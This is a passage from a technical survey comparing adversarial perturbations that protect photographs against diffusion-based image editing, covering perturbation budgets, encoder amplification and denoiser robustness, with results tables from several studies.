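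$$\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\,\big\lVert \hat n(z_t,t)-n\big\rVert^2,\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal{E}(\tilde x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

Averaging over all noise levels and noise patterns takes too much computation, so each PGD step draws one of each at random. The argument from probability is only a heuristic, because raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity it bounds also rises.

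PhotoGuard, which Hadi Salman and colleagues published in 2023, has two attacks. The encoder attack ignores the denoiser. It picks a target image and moves the encoded photograph towards the encoded target. As Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, write it, the attack minimizes

$$\big\lVert \mathcal{E}(\tilde x)-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{target}})\big\rVert^2$$

The editor then starts from a representation that resembles the target's, whatever the prompt is. Mist, another protection tool, combines this objective with AdvDM's and uses a repeating pattern as the target.

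PhotoGuard's diffusion attack works on the finished edit. Let $G(\tilde x,p,n)$ be the picture that the editor returns for prompt $p$ and noise $n$. The attack minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{n}\,\big\lVert G(\tilde x,p,n)-x_{\text{target}}\big\rVert^2$$

where the target may be a plain black image. This objective is the closest to what the owner wants, but the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and the program has to keep the intermediate results in memory.

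Gu and colleagues timed all three attacks on Stable Diffusion 3. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* reports the running time and memory use of both PhotoGuard attacks, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 100 steps.

| Attack | GPU time, Stable Diffusion 3 | GPU time, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Time without a GPU | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 8.4 s | 8.0 s | 5.3 min | 6.5 GB |
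| AdvDM | 14.9 s | – | – | – |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 311 s | 212 s | 45 min | 30.8 GB |

The diffusion attack takes about 26 to 37 times as long as the encoder attack, and in these tests the extra time gained little. In the second study's experiments on generated pictures, the PSNR between protected and unprotected edits was 14.8 dB after the encoder attack and 14.7 dB after the diffusion attack. The encoder attack did slightly more damage as measured by LPIPS, at 0.584 against 0.552.

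A better objective can also replace a larger budget. In *DiffusionGuard*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied inpainting, where the user marks a region to keep, often a face, and the model redraws everything else. They noticed that inpainting models reproduce the details of the kept region at the first denoising step, whereas ordinary diffusion models begin with rough outlines. Their method therefore makes the denoiser's first noise prediction as large as possible, which takes one pass through the denoiser per PGD step.

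The DiffusionGuard paper compares its method with PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion's inpainting model at perturbation budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16/255. At 6/255, DiffusionGuard changed the edits about as much as PhotoGuard did at 16/255. It also matched in 11 seconds of computation what PhotoGuard achieved in 90. The budget needed to disrupt an edit therefore depends on the protection method.

### The same budgets on six models

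Earlier studies had tested only latent diffusion models. Xue and Chen computed perturbations separately against each of three latent and three pixel-space models, with white-box access and budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They used AdvDM's objective throughout, adding the noise directly to the image for the pixel-space models. They then edited the clean and perturbed images with SDEdit and calculated the FID between the edits and a set of real images.

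The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT, which uses a transformer as its denoiser. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, a system that generates a 64×64-pixel image and then enlarges it. Xue and Chen tested DiT and Guided Diffusion on photographs from ImageNet, and the other models on 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits.

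| Model | Type | FID, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT | latent | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel-space | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 1 | pixel-space | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage 2 | pixel-space | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

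Scores for clean images range from 44 to 186, so the changes within a row mean more than the differences between rows. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a budget of 4/255 adds 70 points, 8/255 adds 134 and 16/255 adds 181. A quarter of the largest budget therefore produces almost two fifths of the largest increase, and half produces about three quarters. The results show no sign of a threshold below which the model is safe, although the experiment didn't test budgets below 4/255. The other measures follow the same pattern. The LPIPS distance between an edit and its original is 0.22 for clean images and 0.46, 0.60 and 0.68 for the three budgets.

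For the pixel-space models, FID changes by at most 3 points, and the largest change is an improvement, from 85 to 82. This is consistent with random variation. Some other measures do change at 16/255. SSIM falls from 0.66 to 0.57 for Guided Diffusion and from 0.84 to 0.76 for the second stage of DeepFloyd IF. Part of the perturbation may remain visible in the edited picture, which would lower its similarity to the original without spoiling the edit. Xue and Chen attribute the gap between the two types of model to the encoder, and they later used a pixel-space model to clean protected images.

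The fairest comparison in the table is between DiT and Guided Diffusion, because both were trained on ImageNet and work on 256×256 images. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, FID rises by 89 points for DiT but by only 1 for Guided Diffusion.

The two DeepFloyd rows are weaker evidence. The first stage works on images 64 pixels on a side, which have only a sixteenth as many colour values to perturb as the images given to DiT. The second stage receives a small copy of the picture as a guide, and Xue and Chen left that copy unperturbed. Someone who had only the protected photograph would have to make the guide from it, so the model's input was less distorted in the test than it would be in real use.

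Xue and Chen also tried PhotoGuard's diffusion attack and a newer version of Mist on pixel-space models. Both failed, but the paper shows this with example pictures, not scores. All of these methods were designed for latent models, so their failure doesn't show that an attack built for pixel-space models would also fail.

The four measures in this experiment (FID, SSIM, LPIPS and one based on CLIP) compare the edits with original images, so they don't measure whether an edit follows the prompt. An FID of 225 could come from pure noise, from false texture over a correct edit, or from a picture of something else. The table shows how much the output changes at each budget, but someone trying to misuse the photograph might still accept some of those outputs.

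### Portraits at 2/255

In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller budget. They wanted one perturbation that would disturb two unrelated editors: SDEdit with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and StarGAN v2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that changes facial attributes without denoising. Perturbations made for one kind of editor had worked much less well on the other.

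Their method extends PhotoGuard's encoder attack to several models. They choose a target image with stripes, a moiré pattern or a busy texture, and pass it through the feature extractor $\Phi_k$ of each model $k$. With equal weights, the perturbation then minimizes

$$\sum_k \big\lVert \Phi_k(\tilde x)-\Phi_k(x_{\text{target}})\big\rVert^2$$

Before adding the gradients, the program scales them to the same length so that neither model dominates.

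The test images were face photographs. The scores compare each edit with the intended edit of the unprotected photograph. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM calculated at several image scales, and lower scores mean more disruption.

| Budget | SDEdit, MS-SSIM | SDEdit, PSNR | StarGAN v2, MS-SSIM | StarGAN v2, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 31.3 dB | 0.999 | 49.9 dB |
| 2/255 | 0.646 | 20.6 dB | 0.592 | 15.6 dB |
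| 4/255 | 0.583 | 19.7 dB | 0.554 | 15.9 dB |
| 8/255 | 0.481 | 18.3 dB | 0.426 | 15.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 0.405 | 17.1 dB | 0.291 | 13.2 dB |

A perturbation budget of 2/255 causes 46% of the drop in MS-SSIM that 16/255 causes for SDEdit, and 58% for StarGAN. The returns diminish faster than in Xue and Chen's experiment, though the objectives, images and measures all differ.

SDEdit scores only 0.852 with no perturbation. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, but random sampling is a likely reason, so the proper baseline is 0.852 instead of 1. Small differences in the table are also unreliable. In the paper's main experiment, StarGAN's PSNR was 13.6 dB at 6/255, lower than the 15.1 dB reported here for the larger budget of 8/255.

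The perturbation had access to the feature extractors of both editors, so the 2/255 result is a white-box result on two models.

### One perturbation for many images

All the methods so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that anyone can add to any image, with almost no further computation. The same limit on colour values applies, but the pattern can't adapt to each picture, so one might expect it to need a larger budget.

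*Universal Image Immunization* trains such a pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 10,000 images and their captions. It targets the denoiser's cross-attention between picture and prompt with two objectives. The first makes the model respond to any perturbed image as it would to a picture of a chosen target, such as a tiger. The second pushes the model's response away from the image's real content. A variant trained without photographs, using jigsaw-like synthetic images and the first objective alone, is only slightly weaker.

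The universal pattern had a budget of 10/255, and the image-specific methods had 16/255. The table shows their results on real photographs. PSNR and LPIPS compare edits of protected images with edits of unprotected ones, and the last column is the CLIP similarity between an edit and the photograph it came from. The typical change per colour value is calculated from the PSNR of the protected images.

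| Perturbation | Budget | Typical change | PSNR of edits | LPIPS of edits | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.714 |
| Semantic Attack | 16/255 | 7.3 levels | 16.7 dB | 0.484 | 0.678 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 16/255 | 11.6 levels | 14.5 dB | 0.544 | 0.664 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 16/255 | 11.1 levels | 14.7 dB | 0.605 | 0.652 |
| Universal pattern | 10/255 | 8.2 levels | 14.7 dB | 0.609 | 0.661 |

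The universal pattern roughly matches PhotoGuard on these photographs and distorts them less. The difference in distortion is smaller than the difference in budgets, because the pattern uses most of its 10 levels while PhotoGuard's encoder attack uses about 11 of its 16. Semantic Attack, which disrupts attention separately for each image, had a larger nominal budget than the universal pattern but changed the photographs less.

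The pattern also affected Stable Diffusion 2.0 and InstructPix2Pix, with results close to those of PhotoGuard's encoder attack. Both models belong to the Stable Diffusion family, so this is weak evidence about unrelated editors. Anyone who works out a shared pattern could try to subtract it, but the researchers answer that training can produce many different patterns for the same target.

### Instructions that the owner can't predict

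The owner of a photograph doesn't know what a stranger will ask an editor to do with it, and a perturbation computed for one instruction may fail with another. Gu and colleagues designed SPIN, published in October 2026, for this situation.

SPIN runs only the beginning of an edit and then estimates how the edit would end. For an editor that predicts noise, the estimate comes from rearranging the formula that mixes the image with noise:

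$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat n(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Stable Diffusion 3 needs a slightly different formula. Early in the process the estimate is crude, and it depends on the random noise, so SPIN branches into four random continuations and makes one estimate for each. PGD then maximizes the average cosine distance between these estimates and $z_{\text{ref}}$, the encoded result of editing the clean photograph:

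$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big(1-\cos\big(\hat z_0^{(k)},z_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

This approximates PhotoGuard's targeting of the finished edit without passing a gradient through the whole process, and takes 16 seconds per image instead of 311. Eight continuations took 27 seconds and did not consistently improve the results.

The benchmark contains 500 images, each with its original instruction and five new ones not used to compute the perturbation. All methods had a budget of 8/255. Two AI models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, judged whether each edit failed to follow the instruction or had severe defects. An edit counted as blocked only if both models found at least one of these faults.

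| Method | Stable Diffusion 3, original instruction | Stable Diffusion 3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, original instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 58% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 66% | 64% | 83% | 81% |
| Mist | 56% | 66% | 86% | 83% |
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| SPIN | 90% | 85% | 94% | 91% |

SPIN has the highest rate in every column, and on Stable Diffusion 3 its rate falls much less than AdvDM's when the instruction changes. The rates are hard to interpret because Gu and colleagues give none for unprotected images. An editor sometimes fails without interference, and those failures would count as successful protection. PhotoGuard's encoder attack and Mist both do better on Stable Diffusion 3 with instructions they weren't computed for, which suggests that some of the new instructions are harder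 to carry out. On InstructPix2Pix, even the weakest of the ten methods in the study scored 77%.

The random perturbations described earlier provide a partial baseline. On Stable Diffusion 3, they left a PSNR of 20.8 dB and an LPIPS of 0.280 between the two edits. EditShield reached 19.9 dB and 0.318 with the original instructions, so its optimized perturbations had only slightly more effect than random noise. PhotoGuard's encoder attack reached 19.0 dB and 0.325. Both methods nevertheless have success rates of about 60% in that setting. SPIN reached 11.2 dB and 0.673, far from the random result, so it clearly affects the output, but the share of edits it actually prevents is uncertain.

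Gu and colleagues also varied SPIN's budget and found that going beyond 8/255 made the perturbation more visible but changed the edits only a little more. The other two experiments also showed diminishing returns, though the budget at which they began differed among the three studies.

### When a changed edit still follows the prompt

*Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) scored how well each edit matched its prompt, to test whether edits of protected images still did what the user asked. For example, if a stranger asks an image editor to add a plane to someone's photograph, the perturbation may only lead to a different plane in a different part of the sky. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS would show a large change from the unprotected edit, even though the stranger still got the plane they asked for.

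The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with five random seeds. For photographs protected with PhotoGuard, they had a language model rewrite each caption in two ways, one close to the original and one distant from it. One caption described a young girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin. The close version changed this to a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house, and the distant version changed it to two cats on a couch. The researchers also requested new artistic styles, both for photographs and for artworks protected with Mist or Glaze, a tool that artists use against style imitation.

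They scored how well each edit matched its prompt with CLIP-S, based on CLIP similarity, and PAC-S++, a related score designed to agree better with human judgment. Each percentage is the share of images whose edit matched the prompt at least as well with protection as without it.

| Protection | Requested edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Photograph, close prompt | 54.2% | 61.8% |
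| PhotoGuard | Photograph, distant prompt | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard | Photograph, new style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist | Artwork, new style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze | Artwork, new style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

A perturbation with no effect on the match would score about 50%. Mist and Glaze scored only slightly above that, so their results are better evidence that protection did not hurt the match than that it helped. The improvement is clearer for PhotoGuard, especially with new styles. These counts don't show how large the improvements were.

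The researchers propose that the perturbation makes the encoded image noisier, and that the denoiser fills noisy areas with new content guided by the prompt. To test this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise that had a standard deviation of 5 levels. The average match with the prompt rose in every setting, as it had with PhotoGuard. The paper doesn't state the budgets of the protective perturbations, so its results can't be compared with a particular row of the tables above.

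Prompt matching also doesn't measure whether an edit keeps the original content. If two cats replace the girl in the pink dress, the edit follows the prompt perfectly and does her no harm. The researchers count misuse as successful only if the edit also keeps some of the original content, but their percentages measure only prompt matching, and they rely on example pictures to show what was kept. The protection papers mostly have the opposite problem.

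| Study | What it compares the edit with | What its scores can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and Chen | Original images | Whether the edit follows the prompt |
| Zhang and colleagues | The intended edit of the unprotected photograph | Whether the edit is still usable |
| *Universal Image Immunization* | The unprotected edit and the source photograph | Whether the edit follows the prompt |
| Gu and colleagues | The unprotected edit, and the instruction | How often unprotected edits fail |
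| *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* | The prompt | Whether the original subject survives |

*Universal Image Immunization* describes several of its own example edits, of a man, a cow and a deer, as following the prompt while departing from the original photograph, and counts them as successful protection. They would not qualify under the 2025 study's standard, which requires a noisy and unrelated output.

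Choi and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on this dispute because they applied both kinds of measure to the same edits. Their benchmark has 42 images, mostly celebrity portraits, each with five masks (marked regions to keep) and ten prompts. The table covers the four masks not used to compute the perturbations, all at a budget of 16/255. The match with the prompt is CLIP similarity multiplied by 100, and unprotected images scored 30.72.

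| Protection | PSNR between protected and unprotected edits | Change in match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 14.5 dB | −0.42 |
| Mist | 14.5 dB | +0.07 |
| SDS(−), a variant of AdvDM | 14.3 dB | +0.06 |
| AdvDM | 13.4 dB | +0.25 |
| DiffusionGuard | 13.2 dB | −1.67 |

AdvDM changed the pixels of the edit almost as much as DiffusionGuard did, but the edits matched their prompts slightly better than before. The two methods would have looked nearly equal on PSNR alone. Inpainting may exaggerate the contrast, since the model generates most of the picture from the prompt and AdvDM was not designed for that task.

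When the edit used the same mask as the perturbation, the match between the edited image and the prompt fell by 2.26 points for PhotoGuard and 3.60 for DiffusionGuard. A perturbation of 16/255 can therefore weaken the model's response to the prompt, but PhotoGuard loses most of that effect when someone keeps a slightly different part of the picture.

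## Measurements of what the perturbation does inside the model

Xue and Chen blamed the encoder for the gap between latent and pixel-space diffusion models, and several studies have tested that idea by looking inside the models. They mostly agree that the encoder can turn a faint change in the pixels into a large one in the latent representation. Some seem to disagree about how much the denoiser contributes, partly because they ran different experiments.

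### How far the latent representation moves

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, applied AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist to anime pictures, artworks, landscapes and portraits, all at 16/255. For each image they compared the largest change to any latent value with the largest change to any colour value:

$$\frac{\lVert \mathcal{E}(\tilde x)-\mathcal{E}(x)\rVert_\infty}{\lVert \tilde x-x\rVert_\infty}$$

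They first normalized the two spaces because latent values and colours have different ranges. The ratio was well above 1 for all three methods, and the highest result was about 10. The ratio depends on the single latent value that moved the most.

They then passed the perturbed latents straight to the decoder, without any denoising. The decoded pictures already had the same faults as the finished edits, with garish colours after AdvDM and the target pattern after PhotoGuard or Mist. So the damage was present before denoising. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no score for how closely the faults in the decoded pictures match those in the finished edits.

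In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether protective perturbations change an image's latent more than random noise with the same pixel limit. They perturbed photographs of faces with nine protection methods at 16/255 and made noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise clipped to the same limit. For all nine methods, the protected images were farther from the clean images in latent space, on average, than the noisy copies were.

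The averages come from only four images per method. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels, cut off at 16, changes a typical colour value by about 11.5 levels, which is about as much as PhotoGuard and Mist changed the pixels in the measurements reported earlier and more than several other methods did. The protective perturbations therefore moved the latents further than the noise did without changing the pixels more.

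Random noise may even shrink in the encoder. *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025), a paper on hiding messages in generated images, found that as Gaussian noise increased, the relative error grew about 40 times more slowly in the latent space than in the pixels.

A simplified example shows how the same encoder can dampen random noise and amplify a computed perturbation. With a downsampling factor of 8, each latent cell stands for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values. Suppose a latent value were the sum of those 192 values, each weighted by +1 or −1. If each colour value moved by one level in a random direction, most of the changes would cancel, and the sum would typically move by $\sqrt{192}$, or about 14. PGD uses the gradient to give each change the same sign as its weight, which would move the sum by 192.

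### A measurement that seems to contradict this

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, reached the opposite conclusion about the encoder. In these models the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the latent is a random draw, $z=\mu+\sigma\odot n$. They calculated Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, for five encoders. The constants were 0.63 to 0.88 for the mean and 3.9 to 12.8 for the spread. They concluded that the encoder weakens perturbations aimed at the mean, as most protective perturbations are.

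Each latent value can change a lot even when the Lipschitz constant is below 1, because the latent has far fewer values than the image. Stable Diffusion 1 encodes the 786,432 colour values of a 512-pixel square image as 16,384 latent values, 48 times fewer. If distance means the square root of the total squared change, a constant of 0.67 still lets the typical change per value grow by a factor of up to $0.67\times\sqrt{48}$, or about 4.6. Such constants are estimates, because exact ones are impractical to compute for networks this large. An estimate based on ordinary or random changes would miss the rare directions that PGD finds.

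Another result in the same paper suggests amplification. At 8/255, a change of at most 3.1% of the colour range, latents protected by existing methods had an average similarity of about 0.65 to the clean latents. Qiu and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the original identity survives. But if the similarity is a cosine, like the paper's other latent comparisons, 0.65 also means that the latent moved by at least 76% of its original length, which is a large response to such a small change in the image.

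Their own method, VOID, enlarges the spread instead, so that the encoder's random draw damages the latent. It reduced the similarity to about zero at the same budget. An editing program that uses the mean instead of a random draw would avoid this part of the attack.

### Attacks that leave out the denoiser or the encoder

Xue and colleagues also tested whether the denoiser matters when PGD computes a perturbation. AdvDM's gradient is a product of three factors, of which the middle one describes how the denoiser's prediction responds to its input. A shortcut called score distillation drops that factor:

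$$(\hat n-n)\,\frac{\partial \hat n}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \tilde x}\;\approx\;(\hat n-n)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \tilde x}$$

The last factor contains the encoder's response. The denoiser still makes a prediction, but PGD no longer backpropagates through it. This cut memory use from about 16 to 8 GB and the time per image from about 65 to 30 seconds.

The table gives the FID of SDEdit's results at three editing strengths, where a higher FID means more damage.

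| Objective | Gradient through the denoiser | Weak edit | Medium edit | Strong edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 62 | 73 | 84 |
| Raise the denoising loss (AdvDM) | Yes | 252 | 254 | 297 |
| Raise the denoising loss | No | 243 | 257 | 299 |
| Lower the denoising loss | Yes | 199 | 211 | 221 |
| Lower the denoising loss | No | 206 | 220 | 232 |
| Match a target latent (PhotoGuard, encoder) | Denoiser not used | 342 | 369 | 375 |

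Leaving out the denoiser's response made almost no difference. In the rows where PGD lowers the loss, the perturbation still blurred the edits, which is harder to reconcile with AdvDM's original reasoning. If AdvDM worked by making the image improbable to the model, a perturbation that lowers the denoiser's error should be harmless. Xue and colleagues suggest that lowering the loss pulls the image towards an average of the training data, which would look blurred. The change that both kinds of perturbation make to the latent explains their success better than the denoiser's error does.

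Another way to isolate the denoiser is to skip the encoder and run PGD directly on the latent values. Xue and colleagues used a budget of 0.5 on their normalized scale, nearly ten times the pixel budget, and the denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable. They also tried budgets of 16, 32 and 256 (apparently in 255ths), and SDEdit's results stayed close to the picture decoded from the attacked latent.

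Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar diagnostic for personalization in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, which introduces a protection called AntiPure. They applied an existing attack on DreamBooth to the latents of Stable Diffusion 2.1, with a budget of 16/255 in latent units and 100 PGD steps. The attack alternates between updating the perturbation and fine-tuning a copy of the generator. They then fine-tuned the generator directly on the perturbed latents, so the encoder never processed a perturbed image.

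The decoded latents showed odd changes in style. The fine-tuned generator produced pictures that differed little from them, whereas the ordinary pixel attack had severely distorted the generator's output. The result was similar whether or not the researchers also trained the text encoder.

However, the comparison favours the pixel attack, because a budget of 16/255 is only 0.063 in latent units, while the same budget in pixels may move some latent values about ten times as far. The diagnostic therefore removed the encoder's amplification along with its gradient, so it can't show how the denoiser handles a latent change as large as the encoder produces. Xue and colleagues' trials with larger budgets partly address this, but their evidence also consists of example pictures.

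Peng and colleagues tested the denoiser for weakness in another way. They fine-tuned a generator on a single image until it memorized the image, then had it reproduce the image. If the denoiser couldn't learn a distorted latent, the reproduction should be poor. The reproduction errors for all nine protection methods were in or near the range for clean and noisy images, both with DreamBooth and with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less computing power. The test used only one photograph, but it suggests that the denoiser learns the distorted latent well enough, and that the picture comes out wrong because the latent itself is distorted.

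### The study that blamed the denoiser

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) found the most vulnerable part in the denoiser. Its experiments chose one module $m$ of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a time and searched for the perturbation that changed that module's output $f^m$ the most:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\big\lVert f^m(\tilde x,p)-f^m(x,p)\big\rVert_2\qquad\text{with}\quad \lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_\infty<0.1$$

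The budget is about 26 levels if colours run from 0 to 1, and 13 if they run from −1 to 1. The tests covered 100 images with five prompts each. ResNet blocks, which do much of the denoiser's processing of image features, were the best target. The table shows six of the eight modules. PSNR compares edits of the perturbed images with edits of the originals.

| Module whose output the attack distorts | Match with the prompt | PSNR between edits |
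|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 34.74 | – |
| Random noise | 34.18 | 15.5 dB |
| Encoder | 33.82 | 15.6 dB |
| Denoiser, ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 11.8 dB |
| Denoiser, feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 13.5 dB |
| Denoiser, self-attention | 32.37 | 14.9 dB |
| Denoiser, cross-attention to the prompt | 34.48 | 16.2 dB |
| Decoder | 34.14 | 15.1 dB |

This result appears to contradict Xue and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. The formula perturbs the pixels $\tilde x$ whichever module it targets, so an attack on the ResNet blocks must pass through the encoder, and PGD can use the encoder's amplification to reach them. The 2023 study shows which output is the best target. Xue and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, asked what an attack can achieve without the encoder. Both results could hold if the encoder amplifies the perturbation and the ResNet blocks are the best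 guide to the direction it should take.

The attack on the encoder barely differed from random noise in its effect, and the editing strength may be one reason. The 2023 study used a strength of 0.7, while Xue and colleagues showed edits at 0.2 and 0.3. A higher strength adds more noise at the start, which leaves less of the perturbed latent for the denoiser to work from. The study's attack on the denoiser took that noise into account and targeted the ResNet blocks at every denoising step, whereas the encoder attack used only the encoder's output, before the noise was added. The search was also short, with 15 PGD steps compared with Xue and colleagues' 100, and it had no target image, unlike PhotoGuard's.

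The ranking also changed with the task. On Stable Diffusion's inpainting model, the encoder attack lowered the match with the prompt slightly more than the ResNet attack (33.0 against 33.4). On InstructPix2Pix, the encoder attack changed the edit's pixels more (9.9 against 11.9 dB), but the ResNet attack lowered the match with the prompt more.

Yang and colleagues attacked the training loss of a pixel-space model on 200 images and compared the clean and perturbed versions after each of the denoiser's 37 blocks. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that first shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it, with shortcuts from the early blocks to the late ones. The difference was small in the shrinking half, peaked midway through the enlarging half, and fell before the output, which may explain why the denoiser's internal features make a good target. Yang and colleagues suggest that the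 shortcuts dilute the perturbation's effect by bringing in features from the early blocks, which it hardly changed.

An attack based only on the predicted noise could miss that peak. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) makes this point about latent models and argues that the U-Net's internal features capture everything from fine patterns to the meaning of the image. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to pixel-space models and reports that distorting these features disrupts SDEdit. Its method uses a separate optimization to keep the perturbed image looking natural, which makes it hard to compare with attacks that only cap the change to each colour value.

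A later version of Xue and Chen's *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry* also considers attacks adapted to the model. The evidence so far shows only that disturbing a denoiser through its training loss is much harder than disturbing an encoder through its output.

### Does the added noise wash the perturbation out?

A common explanation of the denoiser's robustness is that the noise an editor adds before denoising overwhelms the perturbation. Qiu and colleagues make this argument for latent models, calculating that the perturbation is only about 0.2 times its original size at step 700 of the noise schedule.

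However, the formula for adding noise scales down both the original picture and the perturbation by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the noise masked the perturbation simply by being large, it would also mask equally faint details of the picture.

Whether it does can be calculated for a pixel-space model. Such models usually represent colours on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 2 units wide, so a budget of 16/255 is $2\times16/255$, or about 0.125. Suppose the editor adds enough noise that the image keeps 90% of its variance, meaning $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, each colour value then shifts by

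$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9}\times0.125}{\sqrt{0.1}}\approx0.38$$

Nobody could detect a shift that small in a single value. But a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and a detector can combine them. Suppose the detector knows the original image and the pattern, and every value has moved by the full budget. It subtracts the original, flips the sign of each remaining value wherever the pattern is negative, adds everything up, and divides by the standard deviation that noise alone would give the total. Without the perturbation, the result is close to 0, give or take 1. With it, the result is about

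$$0.38\times\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx167$$

The same calculation works for other amounts of noise.

| Weight of the image | Weight of the noise | Shift per colour value | Shift of the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 167 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 56 |
| 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.037 | 16 |
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.026 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.6 |

The third row is the middle of Ho and colleagues' schedule, and the fourth has the weight that Qiu and colleagues give for step 700. Even there, the ideal detector would almost never be wrong. The pattern disappears only when nearly all of the photograph does too. A perturbation that uses 11 of its 16 levels would score 115 in the first row instead of 167, and one at 4/255 would score 42.

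The calculation shows that information about the perturbation survives the noise, so the robustness of pixel-space models must come largely from how the denoiser processes its input. It doesn't show that a denoiser will react to the perturbation, because the denoiser is given neither the original image nor the pattern.

Qiu and colleagues' own tests of three methods support the same conclusion. They measured the FID of edits made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from different starting noise steps, with all perturbations at 8/255.

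| Method | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 | Step 700 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 168 | 142 | 57 | 21 | 10 |
| Smooth | 127 | 148 | 158 | 124 | 7 |
| VOID | 286 | 293 | 296 | 301 | 306 |

The noise schedule shrinks all three perturbations by the same factor at each step. ACE loses most of its effect by step 500, while Smooth, which was optimized for later steps, is strongest at that step. VOID doesn't weaken at all. The effect therefore depends on the kind of change the perturbation makes in the latent as well as on the amount of noise.

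### What training on noisy images adds

Xue and Chen attribute the robustness of pixel-space models partly to the denoiser's training on many levels of Gaussian noise. But the training images would not have included anything close to an adversarial perturbation, because random noise moves an image by about one standard deviation along any one fixed pattern, and the perturbation in the example above moves it by 167.

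A better explanation starts from what the training rewards. A denoiser with the lowest possible squared error returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. For such an ideal denoiser, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the estimated clean image by approximately

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\;\delta$$

The covariance describes how the plausible clean images differ from one another. If they vary little along the perturbation's pattern, the estimate barely changes, even if a detector could easily find the pattern.

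As a rough illustration, suppose that the amount of a pattern in natural images is normally distributed and that $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. If the pattern is fine-grained and its amount has a standard deviation of 0.02, about 0.4% of the perturbation remains in the estimate. If the pattern is a broad change of light and shade with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 69% remains. An ideal denoiser therefore removes faint patterns that real images rarely contain and keeps those that could belong to the picture.

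Real denoisers only approximate this ideal, and an attacker can search for inputs on which the approximation is poor. Targeting the features that Shih and colleagues attack may produce such inputs. Still, the formula explains why random noise and fine adversarial patterns can both have little effect on a denoiser.

A latent model's encoder doesn't get this training. It learns to compress clean images so that the decoder can restore them, and that task doesn't teach it to ignore a faint, unnatural pattern. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests this by training a substitute encoder on noisy images to produce the latents of the clean originals.

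Amplification also makes the denoiser's task harder. If a change of 0.125 grows tenfold in the most affected latent values, and the latent scale is comparable, those values shift by about 3.8 standard deviations of the noise in the 90% example, instead of 0.38. That is large enough to distinguish from the noise in individual values. If the change also forms broad shapes or textures, the denoiser is likely to treat them as part of the picture and keep them in the edit.

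## Experiments that perturb the images a model is trained on

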